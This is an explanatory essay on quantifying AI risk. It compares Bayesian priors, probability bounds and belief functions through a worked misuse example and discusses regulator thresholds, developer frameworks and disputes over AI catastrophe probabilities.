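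None of these methods uses p-boxes or belief functions. As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026). Murray and colleagues did consider networks of credal sets and belief functions. They thought these represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but chose Bayesian networks because the imprecise calculations can be demanding. That is a good reason in a network with dozens of linked variables, but a weak one for a model that multiplies four numbers, since finding the bounds takes two multiplications.

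Bounds are more common in other parts of AI research. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses interval probabilities to describe what assessors do not know. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) builds belief functions into neural networks to indicate when a prediction is unreliable, which is a different problem from estimating the chance that somebody misuses a model. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) studies p-boxes in machine learning theory.

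### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts.

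OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework defines an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but it sets no numerical threshold for probability. OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk based on which of three capability tiers the model has reached, safety margins, and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

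Other companies' cyber thresholds also generally lack probabilities, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), and many depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". The developer Magic has one of the few numerical thresholds, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. US aviation regulators are much stricter and require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

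OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or tools may reveal more. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This resembles acting on the plausibility of a danger instead of its probability, although OpenAI calculates neither for this purpose.

### One limit and two priors

Suppose a regulator does set a number, and allows at most 0.001 expected events a year from one kind of misuse. Experts can agree only on a range for each of four inputs:

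| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 to 10 |
| Chance that the model could give decisive help | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Chance that an attempt with this help succeeds | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Chance that safeguards fail to block the help | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The expected number of events a year is the product of the four quantities. It lies between 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 and 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. The lower bound is a thousandth of the limit and the upper bound is 60 times the limit, so the expected number could be below or above the limit.

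A Bayesian can get a verdict by assigning a distribution to each input. With independent uniform priors, the expected number of events is the product of the midpoints, 5.5 × 0.105 × 0.155 × 0.055, or about 0.0049. But when a range covers a factor of ten or more, many analysts would spread probability evenly over ratios instead, so that a value between 0.01 and 0.02 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a log-uniform prior from a to b has a mean of

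(b − a) / ln(b/a).

The four means are then about 3.9, 0.063, 0.085 and 0.039, and their product is 0.0008.

| Priors | Expected events a year | Chance that the true rate is above 0.001 | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0049 | 76% | no |
| Log-uniform | 0.0008 | 20% | yes |

A regulator who saw only the estimate of 0.0008 would not know that another standard prior gives a result six times as high, or that the choice of prior determined whether the risk fell within the limit.

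The Bayesian can reply that the choice between these priors is not arbitrary, because experts can help to make it. For the chance of success, the uniform prior has a median of 0.155 and the log-uniform one a median of 0.055, and an expert may well find one of these much more believable. The best guesses that Murray and colleagues collect serve this purpose. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use a distribution whose mean is

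(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Applying this formula to all four inputs gives a result that depends heavily on the best guesses. If they are 3 attempts, 4%, 5% and 3%, the expected number of events is 0.0008. If they are 4 attempts, 5%, 7% and 4%, it is 0.0014, which moves the estimate from below the limit to above it. Few experts could justify choosing 5% over 7% for something that nobody has observed.

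### What each method recommends next

Some decision rules use the interval directly. Gamma-maximin forbids the release because the worst case is above the limit, while E-admissibility permits either choice. Researchers can also use the interval to work out what evidence would settle the question. Learning one input exactly would not be enough. Even if they found the chance of success was only 0.01, the bottom of its range, the upper bound would still be 0.002. They would have to find two inputs at the bottom of their ranges to show that the risk was acceptable.

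The developer could strengthen the safeguards instead. The table gives the highest failure rate that each kind of analyst would accept, and the number of independent test attacks the safeguards would have to block in a row to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

| Method | Highest acceptable failure rate | Test attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 1 in 600 | 1,800 |
| Uniform priors | 1 in 90 | 270 |
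| Log-uniform priors | 1 in 21 | 60 |

The analyst with log-uniform priors already expects safeguards to fail only 1 time in 26 and would ask for no improvement. The other two analysts would each give the developer a target, and the stricter target requires almost seven times as many tests. The tests are useful only if they resemble real attacks, and real attackers change their methods when one stops working.

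Under both priors, the chance of success accounts for more of the uncertainty than any other input, and its range is also proportionally the widest. All three analysts would therefore study it first, but they would disagree about how much to spend. Suppose withholding the model does society as much harm as 0.001 expected events, so that the limit is the break-even point. Knowing the true rate would then be worth about an eighth of that amount with uniform priors and about two fifths with log-uniform ones. If the inputs may depend on each other in any way, the envelope that Iskandar recommends runs from zero to 98% of that amount, which would justify almost any research budget or none.

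### When the inputs rise together

These calculations with priors treat the four inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models do the same, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling every such link soon becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs.

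In the example, the chance of decisive help and the chance of success might both depend on how capable the model is. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the log-uniform estimate moves above the limit:

| Relationship between the inputs | Uniform priors | Log-uniform priors |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0049 | 0.0008 |
| Help and success rise together | 0.0063 | 0.0014 |
| The same, but safeguards improve as they rise | 0.0038 | 0.0006 |
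| All four rise together | 0.0129 | 0.0055 |

In the third row, the developer protects its more capable models better, and this brings the log-uniform estimate back below the limit. The interval from 0.000001 to 0.06 already allows for every relationship in the table. A Bayesian can instead add a common cause to the network, as Murray and colleagues do for the attacker's skill. But they leave out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, even though they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

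The interval also relies on an unstated assumption that safeguards fail at the same rate for attempts that could succeed as for all attempts. Suppose testers measured the failure rate over all attempts. Most attempts may be clumsy, while the few that could succeed come from skilled people who are also the best at getting past safeguards. The failure rate for those few could be far above 0.1. With no assumption about this dependence, the Fréchet upper limit for a single attempt is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, the chance of help and success with no effective safeguard. With ten attempts a year, the upper bound rises from 0.06 to 0.6. An analyst who reports the narrower interval therefore needs evidence about how safeguards perform against attackers skilled enough to succeed.

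### Disagreement, missing records and incentives

Expert disagreement is one argument for bounds. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and that the spread grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their simulation draws all its inputs from one expert at a time, so the final distribution preserves the disagreement, although its mean does not. Suppose eight of nine experts put the yearly risk at 0.0002 and one puts it at 0.02. The average is 0.0024, which is above the limit only because of the ninth expert. But that expert also sets the upper bound of an interval that covers all nine views, so with either method the regulator has to find out why the ninth expert disagrees.

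The lack of failure data weakens both methods. Five years without an event would have a 99.5% chance if the true rate were at the limit of 0.001 a year, and a 74% chance if it were 0.06. That record would barely distinguish an acceptable risk from one 60 times the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for instance by comparing its estimates with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices with a task. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a phrase such as "significant increase". If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay level, analysts know they should revise it. Bounds are harder to refute, and very wide bounds may never be refuted.

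AI changes quickly, so any verdict is temporary. Suppose a new model raises the highest plausible chance of decisive help from 0.2 to 0.4. The upper bound on the risk doubles to 0.12, and the log-uniform estimate rises from 0.0008 to 0.0014, which exceeds the limit. Bayesian networks help here because an analyst can enter a new test result and update every linked estimate at once. The workshop participants thought that analysts should revise their risk models after events such as a major release, not only on fixed dates, but doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

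Developers have commercial reasons to make their risks look small. A developer that had to report a single number could choose log-uniform priors and pass. If it could report an interval, it could point out that some values inside are acceptable. The regulator can discourage both tactics by fixing the rules in advance. Requiring the upper bound to be below the limit rewards the developer for collecting evidence that narrows the interval, whereas stopping a release only when the lower bound is above the limit rewards it for keeping the interval wide. For a Bayesian assessment, the regulator could specify the priors itself or require the developer to show results for several. Jackson and colleagues also recommend independent evaluators who do not sell services to the companies they audit.

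A developer can also lower its estimate by modelling fewer threats. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in their examples, but they modelled nine scenarios. Many existing estimates may therefore be lower limits on the total risk, as Jackson and colleagues warn, while checking risk against a safety threshold requires an upper limit. The bounds in the example have the same problem because they cover only one kind of misuse. If the limit of 0.001 applied to the combined risk from ten equally risky kinds, each could contribute only 0.0001.

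Some decisions do not depend on these disputes. A safeguard that halves the failure rate halves the expected number of events under any prior, and it halves both the lower and upper bounds. Analysts who disagree about the size of a risk can therefore still agree about which safeguard reduces it most. This does not help a regulator who has to approve or refuse a release today. Given the evidence in the example, the regulator would be relying on caution to refuse the release or on a prior to approve it.

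### Numbers for AI catastrophe

The dispute is sharper for human extinction or a comparable disaster, where analysts often have no detailed model and ask people for a probability directly. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is about 12.6% and the geometric mean is about 1.6%, so the choice of averaging method changes the answer by a factor of about eight.

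Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They call the practice "pseudo-quantification" and object that it gives speculation authority by putting it in numerical form, so they are not asking for wider intervals. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why past data cannot make the estimates reliable. A trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

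Defenders of forecasting reply that stating probabilities makes disagreements visible and lets people check who predicts well. This works for forecasts about the next few years of AI progress, but nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. A better reply is that estimates too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

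In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to show the whole distribution because means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That kind of presentation can leave out how far the mean exceeds a limit. In the misuse example, with log-uniform priors and all four inputs rising together, the true rate has a 63% chance of meeting the limit, yet the mean is more than five times the limit. About 98% of the expected events come from the cases in which the rate is too high. A regulator who wants to limit expected harm therefore cannot ignore the mean, even though most cases meet the limit.

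Lohn, who helped write up the workshop, argues for belief functions instead. Lohn accepts ordinary probability for common events such as computer intrusions, but thinks ignorance dominates for AI catastrophe. Lohn therefore argues that policymakers should ask how likely a catastrophe is, and also how strong the evidence is for it and against it. The answers give three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

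On this account, the two groups of forecasters may disagree less than they seem to. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. The sceptics' 0.001 could come from 0.0005 for, 0.4995 against and 0.5 ignorance. The concerned group's 0.25 could come from 0.0005 for, 0.0015 against and 0.998 ignorance. Both groups would then see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but would differ over the evidence that it won't. These figures are illustrative, because nobody had asked the forecasters for them. If the two groups answered this way, researchers would know which evidence to discuss.

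Analysts must also choose how to convert the numbers into a probability. *Epistemic Deep Learning* describes a common alternative that divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. With this method, the concerned group's three numbers would give a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the sceptics' numbers would give about 0.25 instead of 0.001.

Combining experts raises the same difficulty. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe:

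| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The belief varies by a factor of ten even though neither expert's stated confidence changes. Asking the experts what the remainder means would remove most of this variation, which supports Lohn's case for the extra questions. It would not show whether the experts are independent, which they may not be, since people who study AI risk have often read the same arguments. Lohn proposes a form of averaging for experts who share their evidence, but accepts that having several rules that give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming.

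Lohn also expects that great ignorance may produce alarmingly large plausibilities, which could motivate stronger policies. But a plausibility can be near 1 simply because there is little evidence against something. A person with almost no evidence either way about an alien invasion would also have to give it a plausibility near 1, yet Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about one.
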